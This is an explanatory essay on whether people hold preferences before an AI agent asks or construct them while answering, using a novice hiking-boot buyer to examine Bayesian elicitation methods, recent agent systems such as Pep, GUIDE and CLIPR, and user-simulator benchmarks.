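# Preference construction and preference retrieval in dialogue between people and AI agents

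## What it would mean to hold a preference before being asked

Preference elicitation is any way of getting people to express what they prefer, whether through questions, choices, ratings or prices. Economists have used it to put a value on cleaner air, and physicians use a form of it to help patients choose treatments. AI agents, programs built on language models that search, book or buy on a person's behalf, now do it in conversation. In each setting, the person may already have had the preference or may have formed it while answering. Psychologists and economists have argued about this since the 1970s, and computer scientists now disagree about it too. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend to treat a user's intent as hidden but stable, whereas researchers in human-computer interaction hold that users construct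 it through reflection and comparison.

Suppose someone who has never hiked asks an agent for hiking boots. She can give a size and a budget of $150, but she has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, which affects where she can walk safely. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), which gives this example, argues that most agents assume an expert user who can state her preferences in full when asked. This novice can't, and she may have no answer even if the agent clearly asks how deep she wants the lugs. It is harder to say whether she has no preference about lug depth or has one she can't yet state.

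### Preferences as answers to a questionnaire

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as comparative, so a person can like a pair of boots without preferring it to anything. Dialogue researchers often use the word more narrowly to mean the value a person wants for some feature, such as a price limit. The two uses are compatible because a person with a price limit ranks boots within it above otherwise identical boots that exceed it.

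In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) make the definition exact with an imaginary questionnaire that has one question for every pair of options x and y. For each pair, a person must answer that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. Her preferences are the answers she would give if she had to fill it in. On this account, it is easy to hold a preference before anyone asks, because she need never have seen the questionnaire or thought about the pairs. The novice surely prefers a pair of boots at $140 to the same pair at $150, though she has never thought about it.

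Write x ≽ y when she finds x at least as desirable as y. Osborne and Rubinstein place two conditions on her answers.

- Completeness: for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. Given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent, and she leaves no pair unranked.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. If one boot is at least as good as another, and that one at least as good as some third boot, she must also find the first at least as good as the third.

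Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ~ y, means that x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.

People often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein posted 36 questions online, each comparing two of nine holiday packages, and only 15% of roughly 1,300 respondents answered without a violation. A quarter of them gave intransitive answers about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with the features listed in a different order.

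The novice's preferences, though, fail the completeness condition. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, lists replies that the questionnaire rules out, including "They are incomparable", "I don't know what x is" and "I have no opinion". A novice answering a question about lugs honestly would say more or less the same things.

Economists usually then replace the ranking with a utility function u, which gives every option a number so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). This requires the ranking to be complete, because any two numbers can be ordered. Let a be a light pair of boots with a shallow tread at $140, b the same pair at $150, and c a heavier pair with a deep tread at $140. The novice prefers a to b but has no view on how c compares with either. Her lack of a view can't be recorded as indifference, because if c ~ a, then since a ≻ b, transitivity yields c ≻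 b, and she has no view on that pair. Assigning c any number would also attribute to her a view she lacks: if the number is at least u(a), the function ranks c no lower than a, and if it is less than u(a), the function ranks a above c.

Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options can also be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by giving the least desirable options the number 1, removing them, giving the least desirable of the rest the number 2, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a weaker kind of function for incomplete rankings, where a preferred option always gets a higher number but a higher number doesn't always mean the option is preferred. An agent that scored boots this way could not tell from the scores whether the user preferred c to a or had never compared them.

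Speaking of "the answers she would give" also assumes that her answers do not depend on how someone asks. Economists and psychologists call this assumption procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) explains it by comparison with weighing. One can find the heavier of two objects by setting them against each other on a pan balance or by putting each in turn on a sliding scale, and the order is the same either way. Asking the novice which pair she would take is like using the balance, and asking what she would pay for each pair is like using the scale. If she would take the heavy pair but name a higher price for the light one, the questionnaire has no single set of answers to record. Psychologists have found many such preference reversals.

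### Four reasons for silence

The novice's first message mentions only size and budget. Such omissions are common. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches many sources and writes up what it finds. First queries left out the scope of the question in 45% of the 176 cases coded, terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The sample is very small, and counting omissions doesn't explain them. There are at least four possible reasons.

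A person may already hold a preference but not mention it. For example, a novice shopping for boots may know that she wants waterproof ones but not say so because she assumes everybody does. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on shopping and travel tasks with simulated users, includes preferences of this kind, such as shoe size. The user already holds them and will state them if the agent asks.

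A person who asks an agent for hiking boots may have a relevant preference but not recall it. For example, two winters ago she may have got blisters from a borrowed pair of snow boots with a narrow toe and decided never to wear narrow boots again. She hasn't changed her mind, but asking for hiking boots doesn't remind her of that decision. "Anything else?" might not remind her either, but "Have boots ever hurt you?" probably would. AcCoRD puts forgotten preferences in the same category as unmentioned ones. They differ for an agent, because it needs to ask a question with the right cue to bring out a forgotten preference.

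She cannot say, for example, how firmly the boot should hold her ankle, but she will know within a minute of lacing up a pair. Jo and colleagues describe much of human intent as tacit in this way, meaning that people have an intuitive sense of what they want but struggle to express it. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that inherent preferences, as opposed to constructed ones, have the most influence when people experience the objects themselves.

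Finally, she may not have formed a preference at all. She did not know that soles differ, so she has no preference about lug depth to report. AcCoRD calls this a triggered preference. In its example, a runner learns from the agent that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates and then "realizes" that she wants them. The verb is ambiguous because it can suggest that she is recognising an old want, although AcCoRD defines a triggered preference as one that did not exist at the start.

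People can struggle to state a preference when simply asked, even about everyday products rather than specialist equipment. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every one of them wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. The researchers sort features by what the user needs to judge them. The user needs only a question for search features, options to see or try for experience features, and expert knowledge for credence features.

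### Lacking a fact and lacking a valuation

The novice who cannot answer the question about lug depth lacks both a fact (what deep lugs do) and a valuation (how much added weight she would accept for more grip).

A small calculation separates them. Suppose that deep lugs lower her chance of a bad slip on a wet day from p to q and add m grams to her boots. Let s stand for how bad a slip would be for her and k for how bad each extra gram is. Deep lugs are then the better choice for her if

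(p − q) · s > m · k.

The agent can look up or estimate p, q and m. It cannot look up s and k, though only their ratio matters. If the lugs cut the risk from 10% to 5% and add 100 g, she should want them when s/k exceeds 100/0.05 = 2,000, meaning she would rather carry an extra 2 kg all day than have one certain slip. This is a strange comparison, and she may well never have considered anything like it.

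Even giving the novice facts takes some care. *The Implications of Sports Biomechanics Studies on the Research and Development of Running Shoes* reports that each extra 100 g per foot raises oxygen uptake by about 1% in running, but hikers mostly walk. *The Impact of Footwear on Occupational Task Performance and Musculoskeletal Injury Risk* describes an experiment in which participants with a 16 kg load wore military boots of either 500 g or 801 g, with the same shallow tread of 3–4 mm. They used less energy in the lighter boots when running, but not when walking. The bouts lasted five minutes on a treadmill, so a day in the hills could be different. Still, an agent that passed on only the running figure would steer the novice towards light boots with a fact that may not apply to her.

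Philosophers draw a similar distinction between preferences that change because beliefs change and preferences that change because basic evaluations do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well lose the preference while still caring about her teeth as much as before. The novice could gain a preference in the same way. She already dreads falling, and when she learns that deep lugs grip, she comes to prefer them without any change in what she values.

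It is disputed how much this explanation can cover. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that information, prices and income could explain a wide range of apparent changes in taste, including fashion and the effects of marketing, while the underlying preferences stayed fixed. The encyclopedia entry casts doubt on this because formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints. In the boots example, the Stigler–Becker position requires that s/k already had a value for her and that the explanation of lugs only gave her a first occasion to use it.

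### Three umpires and three views

Slovic begins his article with a joke about baseball umpires, quoted from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire says, "I call them as I see them." The second claims to call them as they are. The third disagrees: "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler find a theory of value in each remark. In the first, a person's values are as real as her body temperature, but her own reading of them may be inaccurate or biased. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people commonly construct their values during elicitation, as the umpire's call makes a pitch a strike. Tversky and Thaler thought the third theory fit the research best.

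On the retrieval view, the user holds the relevant preferences before the conversation, in the way she knows the multiplication table. The agent's task is to get her to state them.

On the construction view, people form many of their preferences when they are asked about them, using what the task supplies, such as the wording of a question or the options shown. Slovic applies this view to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

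On the discovery view, the user has stable dispositions that she cannot state in advance but recognises when she sees or tries options. The closest comparison is body temperature, which a person always has but needs a thermometer to measure.

The views lead to different expectations about the novice.

| Why she is silent | Retrieval view | Construction view | Discovery view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not mention it (waterproofing) | A question gets the answer | A question gets the answer, since the want is simple and familiar | A question gets the answer |
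| Did not recall it (narrow toes) | Any good reminder brings back the same answer | Different reminders bring up different considerations, and her answer may vary with them | A reminder works, and so does the sight of a narrow boot |
| Knows it only on sight (ankle support) | A well-chosen question should be enough | Her verdict depends partly on which pairs she tries and in what order | She settles on the same fit whichever pairs come first |
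| Has not formed it (grip against weight) | Once she has the facts, her ranking follows from what she already valued | She works out a trade-off on the spot, and another way of asking could produce another trade-off | With facts and some trials, she arrives at one trade-off that she could not have stated |

All three views lead to the same prediction about waterproofing, so a test in which users only withhold what they know cannot distinguish between them. Ankle support is more informative because an experimenter can reorder the boots and see whether her verdict changes.

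The trade-off between grip and weight is harder to interpret, since the novice will probably give an answer whichever view is right. The encyclopedia's account of incomplete preferences distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some gaps have exactly one resolution. They usually arise because the person lacks knowledge or has not reflected, and a complete ranking lies behind them. The retrieval and discovery views both need the gap about lugs to be of this kind. Other gaps have several possible resolutions and nothing settles in advance which one the person will reach, as the construction view implies. Still others cannot be resolved, as when someone cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. An agent that explains lugs and hears "deep ones, please" has seen one resolution and cannot tell whether others were possible. Finding out would require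 giving the same facts to comparable novices and varying the question, the order or the examples.

Different views may also be right about different features. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, report that most researchers take a middle position between existing and constructed preferences, in which consumers construct their preferences while they are new to a product. While buying one pair of boots, the novice might retrieve her budget, discover how tightly she likes a boot to hold her ankle, and construct a trade-off between grip and weight.

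## The retrieval view, in which the user knows and the agent asks

Many engineers, with good reason, build agents on the retrieval view, which assumes that the boot buyer already knows what she wants.

Stable preferences make choices predictable. A catalogue of 75 investment portfolios contains 2,775 pairs, too many for an agent to ask about. If an investor's choices follow from how much she cares about risk, fees and returns, the agent can ask a few questions about those and predict which portfolios she would choose. If her preferences shifted with every question, her answers about ten pairs would reveal little about the eleventh.

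Also, if a user's preferences are stable, an agent's guesses about them can be right or wrong. The guess that a buyer wants waterproof boots is true or false only if there is a fact about what she wants. Without that fact, it is hard to say what would count as a mistake, and researchers would have nothing to score the guess against.

Finally, on the retrieval view, the agent should give way when the user corrects it about what she wants. If it recommends light boots and a shopper replies that she wanted grip, she is the authority and the agent should change its recommendation. Her approval would count for less if the agent had produced her preference, since it could then win her approval by talking her into whatever the shop had in stock.

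### Learning weights from answers

The retrieval view has a standard mathematical form, which Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combine with a language model. They describe each option x by a list of feature values φ(x), and the user by a list of weights w, one for each feature. The utility of an option is the weighted sum

u(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

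Suppose a boot has two features, grip and lightness, each scored from 0 to 1. The heavy boot with the deep tread scores (1, 0) and the light boot with the shallow tread scores (0, 1). A buyer with weights (3.2, 1) gets a utility of 3.2 from the heavy boot and 1 from the light one.

People don't always choose the option with the higher utility, so the model adds a logistic choice rule:

P(she chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

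If the utilities are equal, she chooses x half the time. With a gap of 2.2, as here, she chooses the better option 90% of the time.

The agent doesn't know w. It starts with a probability for each possible w, called the prior, and after hearing an answer it applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) · p(w).

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability and the others lose it. The result is called the posterior.

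To choose a question, the agent measures its uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely possibilities and 0 when one possibility is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. The agent can calculate this gain for every candidate question before asking any, and it asks the one with the highest gain.

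Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about the boot buyer. Either she mostly values grip, with weights (3.2, 1), or she mostly values lightness, with weights (1, 3.2). The agent asks which of the two boots she would take. Under either hypothesis, she gives the answer that matches her weights 90% of the time. If she picks the heavy boot, the probability that she values grip becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

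Entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47. It falls by the same amount if she picks the light boot, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Asking her to choose between two nearly identical boots would yield almost no information, because under either hypothesis she would be about equally likely to pick each one.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that the same quantity can be written as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

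expected gain = (agent's uncertainty about the answer) − (user's uncertainty in giving it).

In the boots example this is 1 − 0.47. The best questions are therefore ones whose answers the agent can't predict but the user can give easily. An older method tried to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Under that method, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, would split the range in half and ask whether its owner preferred 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that even a question with identical options is optimal by the older method's standard. Users found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

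These methods can predict what real people choose. In Handa and colleagues' system, a language model lists ten features that might matter, a Bayesian calculation selects a comparison, and the language model puts it into plain English. About 40 people in each condition answered questions about their taste in news for five minutes, then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The system predicted their choices better when it selected comparisons by information gain than when a language model made them up, but open-ended questions written by a language model led to far better predictions than either kind of comparison. Accurate predictions also do not show that people had these preferences before the questions began, because someone could form a preference while answering and still hold it a few minutes later.

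### An answer from someone with no view

Now suppose the buyer has never weighed grip against lightness and has no view, but picks a boot at random to be helpful. If she says "the heavy one", the posterior for grip is 0.9, and if she says "the light one", the posterior for lightness is 0.9. Either way, the agent records a gain of 0.53 bits from an answer that contained no information about her preferences.

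Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. If the user answers three questions at random, the agent still ends up at least 90% sure of a preference. There is a one in four chance that all three answers agree, which puts the posterior at 0.999. Otherwise two agree and one doesn't, and the posterior is 0.9.

The agent may stop even sooner. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, and show that the agent should stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. After the first answer, a second question of the same quality has an expected gain of 0.21 bits. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.3 bits per question, the agent asks once, gets a random answer and stops.

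A defender of the retrieval view can reply that the fault lies in the choice model, which can be improved. The simplest improvement is to let the user decline to answer. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" option, but that is for someone who finds the options similar in value, and the novice isn't indifferent between the boots. "I don't know" would suit her better. If she chose it instead of picking a boot to be polite, the agent would leave its probabilities unchanged.

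The agent can also allow for users who answer at random. Suppose it starts with a 40% probability that she prefers grip, 40% that she prefers lightness and 20% that she has no view. When she picks the heavy boot, the probabilities become 72%, 8% and 20%. Allowing for random answers makes the agent less overconfident about grip, but the agent has still learned nothing about whether she has a view. To help detect random answers, it can ask a second, equivalent question and look for contradictions. If her answers agree, the probability that she has no view falls to 13%, and if they conflict, it rises to 41%.

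Checking for consistency can't distinguish a user who has cared about grip for years from one who makes up her mind while answering the first question and then sticks to it, because their answers will be equally consistent. It also can't reveal whether the wording of the questions pushed a user towards grip each time.

The formula's measure of the user's uncertainty is also flawed. It calculates how hard a question is from the gap in utility between the options, so a choice between a very grippy boot and a very light one counts as easy. The novice may find it hard because she doesn't know what the features do for her. If the agent does conclude that she has no view, the model doesn't specify a next step. Bayes' rule changes the agent's beliefs about w while w stays the same, so the calculation can't represent an explanation that gives her a weight she didn't have before.

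### What Pep, GUIDE and CLIPR ask

Three systems from 2026 show how extensively designers have applied the retrieval view and where each system depends on the user's preferences being fixed.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Pep, a method for users about whom the agent has no history. There may be 20 to 30 ways to adjust an answer to a medical or mathematical question, such as changing its tone or level of detail. Each user cares about only two to four of them, and the agent can ask only five questions. Pep therefore learns from the complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together. Someone who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions too, so one answer changes the estimates of many preferences that the agent never asks about. In some domains Pep picks the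 question with the highest expected information gain, and in others it asks about the preference with the most uncertain estimate, depending on which worked better in validation.

Bose and colleagues score the final responses on a scale where a generic response gets 0% and a response written with the user's full profile gets 100%. Pep averaged 80.8% across four domains, compared with 68.5% for a much larger model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions.

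The comparison looks less impressive next to a third method, which used no questions and assigned every user the population's average preferences. This method scored 75.5%, about five points below Pep with its five questions but above the reinforcement-learning model. Pep's choice of questions also made little difference. Questions adapted to the user closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the full profile, while random questions closed 21%. Most of Pep's success seems to come from its information about other users.

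GUIDE (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends investment portfolios. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each of which ranks all the portfolios, and chooses the question that should most reduce the disagreement among those rankings. This is a sensible refinement, because estimating a weight more precisely doesn't help if the ranking stays the same. GUIDE can ask the investor to compare two portfolios or two priorities, ask whether she follows some rule, or interpret a statement in her own words. It starts with an estimate of her preferences from survey data on similar investors.

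The measure of success here is regret, the utility an investor loses by taking the recommended portfolio instead of the best one in the catalogue. In simulations with five types of investor, GUIDE's average regret fell from 0.278 after one turn to 0.038 by the fifth. Handa and colleagues' method had a regret of 0.678 after one turn. For some investors, GUIDE's regret later rose again, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to late questions that disturbed an already good estimate.

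*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that chooses its questions with a language model instead of an information-gain formula. CLIPR starts from example requests such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich". The model looks for differences among the possible responses, such as hot or cold, that the conversation hasn't yet settled. It asks the user about these until it judges that it has enough information, and then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

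With simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83.3% of the time on kitchen tasks, 67.1% on fetching objects and 47.8% on tidying a house. GATE, an earlier method that asks similar questions but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules, scored 64.0%, 60.3% and 33.8%. Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested CLIPR with 30 people. It was right 84.0% of the time on tasks like those it had asked about, against 69.5% for GATE, but the two were close on less familiar tasks, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Nearly all participants (96.7%) agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. They would be expected to agree if CLIPR had retrieved their preferences, but they might also agree with a reasonable rule that they had only just adopted.

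All three designs take the user's preferences as given:

- In Pep, the hidden quantity that the agent tries to infer is a finished profile. Bose and colleagues instruct the simulated user not to make up any preference missing from it, and they say that they do not address helping users form new ones.
- In GUIDE, each simulated investor has a hidden set of weights. The system has a "discovery" phase, but it adds new dimensions to the agent's model of the investor, whose own weights never change. The hidden utilities also have the linear form that GUIDE assumes, which makes them easier to recover, and Tiwari and colleagues have yet to test the system on people.
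- In CLIPR, stable preferences are an explicit assumption. The system revises its rules to correct mistakes in elicitation, and it accepts a revision only if the new rules do at least as well on recent decisions that the user has already judged. If someone who always took coffee after lunch learns that it is keeping her awake and gives it up, her earlier verdicts could count against the new rule.

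### Goals written in advance

User simulators, which researchers use to train and test agents, rely on the same assumption. A user simulator is a program, usually a language model, that plays the user, and its designers have to specify that user's preferences.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to consider where a conversation is heading by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply with a user simulator, and rewarding replies that lead to good results. In the writing task, the simulator has a "goal document", a finished Medium article, and the reward depends partly on how closely the agent's draft resembles it. The simulator is instructed to make "vague or incomplete demands" early on, to save effort. The paper's introduction acknowledges that real users sometimes begin with an imprecise understanding of their own needs, but the simulated user understands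 its needs exactly and holds them back. The resemblance measure would not reward the agent for suggesting a better opening than the article's.

Even so, in a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the resulting model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Presumably few of them started with a finished article in mind, so training an agent on fixed goals can evidently be useful even when its users don't have fixed goals.

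*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on travel planning. Its simulated traveller has a complete list of preferences from the start, and reveals one when the agent asks about the right topic or has gone too long without making progress. The traveller also speaks indirectly, so one who wants direct flights might say, "I always keep my schedule packed tight". The paper says that a user's intent "emerges and evolves across interaction", but in this test only the agent's knowledge of the list evolves. Even with a complete list to retrieve, the models of mid-2025 did poorly. On average, their answers matched every preference only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking.

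Later benchmarks have kept the design. In *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026), no car meets all of a buyer's requirements, and the agent has to work out which one she would give up most readily. Kurmaz draws the importance of each requirement at random and then has a language model write a personal story to match. Real buyers may not have considered which requirement to drop until they learn that no car meets them all. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), which tests whether agents remember users across sessions, goes further in preventing the user from learning. If a reply breaks one of the simulated user's preferences about how the agent should respond, the user must ignore any helpful information in it until the agent complies. Even *AcCoRD*, which includes preferences that the agent triggers, formally defines the user by a goal and a finite set of preferences.

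Researchers have good reason to fix users' preferences in these tests, because they need known correct answers to measure regret or accuracy. If a user's preferences changed during the test, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had asked badly or the preferences had shifted. Bose and colleagues defend their simulated users as a way to isolate the elicitation strategy. This is reasonable as experimental control, but high scores on such tests can't support the retrieval view, because the designers gave every user a profile to retrieve.

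Assuming that the user can answer anything also affects which agents look good. Saracay and colleagues argue that the best strategy with such a user is to ask her many questions at the start. They found that one model, GPT-5.2, asked a median of nine questions.

### Complete preferences over outcomes

The novice who has never heard of lugs seems to be a counterexample to the retrieval view, because she has no preferences about lugs to retrieve. The best defense of the view is that it only requires her to have preferences about outcomes, such as not slipping and not getting tired. She had those long before she opened the shop's website, and an explanation of lugs only tells her which boots produce which outcomes.

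The reply fits easily into the mathematics. Let vᵢ be the value she places on outcome i, and let bᵢⱼ be her belief about how much feature j changes that outcome. Her weight on the feature is then

wⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢⱼ vᵢ.

In the earlier example, deep lugs cut the chance of a bad slip by 5 percentage points and added 100 g. If she values a bad slip at −s and each extra gram at −k, her weight on deep lugs is 0.05s − 100k. The explanation gives her this weight without changing s or k.

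Bose and colleagues give a more serious example, although they use it to make a different point. A pregnant woman asks an AI assistant what to do about a headache. She can't say that she wants to avoid ibuprofen, because she doesn't know that it could harm the fetus. She already wants a healthy baby and lacks a fact about a drug, so it would be odd to conclude that she has yet to form a preference.

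Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) formalize a similar mismatch in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* In their example, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from her current account and leaves her with overdraft fees. They define a request as misaligned with the user's true goal if some sequence of actions would satisfy the request without achieving the goal. The customer's goal never changes, but she states it badly because she has false beliefs about what the chatbot will do. Sikes and Sreedharan stipulate the true goals in their experiments, so their work shows that the idea is coherent but not that people have such goals.

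If the reply is right, agents should ask different questions. A shopping agent would ask the novice whether she walks on wet rock and how much she minds a heavy boot, and work out the lug depth itself. The assistant would ask the woman with the headache whether she is pregnant. Explanations would also be less worrying, because they would supply only beliefs, which can be checked for accuracy. A related idea in economics, the discovered preference hypothesis, holds that people also need practice and feedback to learn what they want.

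The reply works best when one option is better in every respect the user cares about, or when one outcome matters far more than the rest, as with the pregnant woman. It works less well for the novice choosing boots. She prefers not slipping to slipping, and a lighter boot to a heavier one, but completeness also requires her to have a view on every trade-off between risk and weight.

Suppose she is sure that she would carry an extra 100 g to cut the risk of a slip by 20 percentage points, but not to cut it by half a percentage point. Then s/k is between 500 and 20,000. The earlier threshold for deep lugs, 2,000, is within that range, so she can have clear preferences about both outcomes and perfect information about lugs, and still have no answer to whether she wants deep lugs. More facts about boots won't narrow the range. The agent could ask whether she would carry 100 g to cut the risk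 by 5 points, but that is the same question in plainer words.

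## The construction view, in which the answer is formed while answering

If an agent asks the novice whether she would carry an extra 100 g to cut her risk of a slip by 5 percentage points, she will probably give an answer, even though nothing she believed or wanted beforehand settles it. On the construction view, she forms her answer on the spot, and it depends partly on how she reasons. Slovic writes that people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions don't read their preferences off a "master list". He calls such a person an "adaptive decision maker", a term from the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson.

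An adaptive decision maker changes her method to suit the task. Payne, Bettman and Johnson compared methods by counting the mental steps in each. Suppose a shop has 40 pairs of boots with six features each. To apply the weighted-sum formula from the retrieval view, a shopper would have to read six values for each pair, multiply each by a weight, add up the results and compare the totals. That takes about 720 steps, while choosing the pair with the best grip and ignoring the other features takes about 80. She might do the full calculation for two pairs, but is unlikely to do it for 40. Two shoppers with the same concerns could therefore rank the same two pairs differently because one saw them alone and the other saw them among 38 more.

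None of these researchers thinks that people construct every preference. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999), for example, makes the claim only about "many expressions of preference". The novice doesn't need to construct a preference for dry socks over wet ones.

The view also allows for lasting values. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade interpret psychological research as implying that people lack preferences in the economist's sense, and ask what people have instead. Broad values may be part of the answer. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (2026) tests survey methods on ten life values because, according to earlier research, these usually take years to change. Preferences among consumer products are messier and depend more on the situation.

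### Deriving an answer from basic values

In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views of how people answer questions about what they want. In one, people hold articulated values that give them a ready answer to practically any such question. In the other, they hold a few basic values and have to derive specific answers from them. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) takes the second view: "People cannot know what they want in all possible situations." To work it out, people look for cues in their surroundings, which may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative.

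Basic values can support more than one answer. The novice doesn't want to get hurt, so she could infer that she needs deep lugs, because they grip, or light boots, because tired hikers stumble. If she starts with only a basic value, her conclusion depends on which inference she happens to make, whereas the retrieval view's defender credited her with a definite value for every outcome.

The two views call for different ways of interviewing. If people have articulated values, the interviewer should ask a clear question and avoid influencing the answer. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Knowing What You Want* (1980) describes this assumption as "an article of faith" among researchers who treat their questions as neutral tools. Under this assumption, if two wordings get different answers, at least one of them was a bad question.

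If people have only basic values, a short neutral question may be a poor choice, because it leaves them to rely on the most readily available cue. The interviewer has to supply facts and suggest different angles, both of which can influence the answer. *Measuring Labile Values* ("labile" means easily changed) warns that an interviewer can introduce random errors, push answers consistently in one direction or make them too extreme. But it suggests there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure.

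Some medical guidance follows the construction view. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) accept that people facing new and complex decisions often lack stable or clear preferences. They describe exercises in which patients consider what a treatment would be like physically, emotionally and socially, compare themselves with other patients, and trade features off against each other. Patients who had already worked out their values would not need these exercises, only the facts. In *Value Awareness*, Fischhoff and Barnato (2019) criticise end-of-life planning for assuming that patients will choose appropriately once they have relevant information. They propose awareness of one's values as a better goal than rational choice.

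### Starting points, prominent features and dominance

People can come up with a number by adjusting one that is already there, which psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. In 1968, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people pricing an attractive gamble seemed to start from the amount they could win and lower it to account for the risks, but so roughly that the price still depended mostly on the starting amount.

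Suppose the novice is sure the deep-treaded pair is worth at least $120 to her and no more than $180, but has no view about the prices in between. The agent asks whether she would pay more or less than $220, and then what she would pay. She can work down from $220 and stop as soon as the price seems tolerable, at about $180. If the agent had started with $90, she could have worked up and stopped at about $120. Both answers are honest, but they differ by the full width of the range in which she has no view.

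Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, favour another explanation for many anchoring effects, which is that considering the first number brings to mind information that fits it. When the novice is asked about $220, she thinks of what makes boots expensive, and those thoughts are still on her mind when she names her own price. They cite reaction-time experiments indicating that people can retrieve information consistent with the anchor more easily, but accept that this may not explain every case.

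People also rely on whichever feature seems most important. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, participants first adjusted pairs of options until the two were equally good. One pair might be a faster typist and a more accurate one. In a later session, participants chose between the options they had made equal, and they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature, such as the more accurate typist. If the options were truly equal to them, neither should have had an advantage. Choosing this way takes less effort than working out a trade-off, and it is easier to justify. The novice, for example, can justify her choice to herself and others by saying she took the safer pair.

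However, she may be unable to judge the feature she considers most important. *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes* (MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros, 2007) distinguishes crux attributes, which matter to people but are hard to assess, from sentinel attributes, which are easy to assess and seem to go with them. For the novice, grip on wet rock might be a crux attribute and a chunky-looking sole its sentinel. She could tell the agent that she wants grip and then choose by how chunky the sole looks. If the chunky sole were slippery, the agent would draw a false conclusion about grip.

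When two features favour different options, she can also change the problem until they no longer do. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so choosing it requires no trade-off. Slovic, drawing on work by Henry Montgomery, describes how people create dominance by discarding differences they decide are inessential or adding features that favour one side. A novice who leans towards the heavy pair might tell herself that she will only be out for two hours, so the weight hardly matters, and then notice that the heavy pair also looks better with jeans. The heavy pair is now better on everything she is still considering. She finds the choice easy, but she has never worked out how much weight she would accept for more grip.

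### The order of questions put to memory

Weber and Johnson treat preferences as products of memory. To decide how much she likes something, a person answers a series of questions from memory, usually without noticing. She recalls what is good about it until nothing more comes to mind, and then what is bad about it, or the other way round. The order depends on the task. Someone picking one of three CDs starts with what she likes about each, but someone rejecting one of the three starts with their faults. A homeowner setting a price for her house thinks first of its good points, while a buyer may begin with the drawbacks.

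The order of recall matters because recalling some things temporarily blocks others. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved house and has almost remembered her new phone number when a customer service representative reads out the old one. She then can't recall the new number at all. Similarly, a seller who has just thought of her home's good points will find its faults harder to recall.

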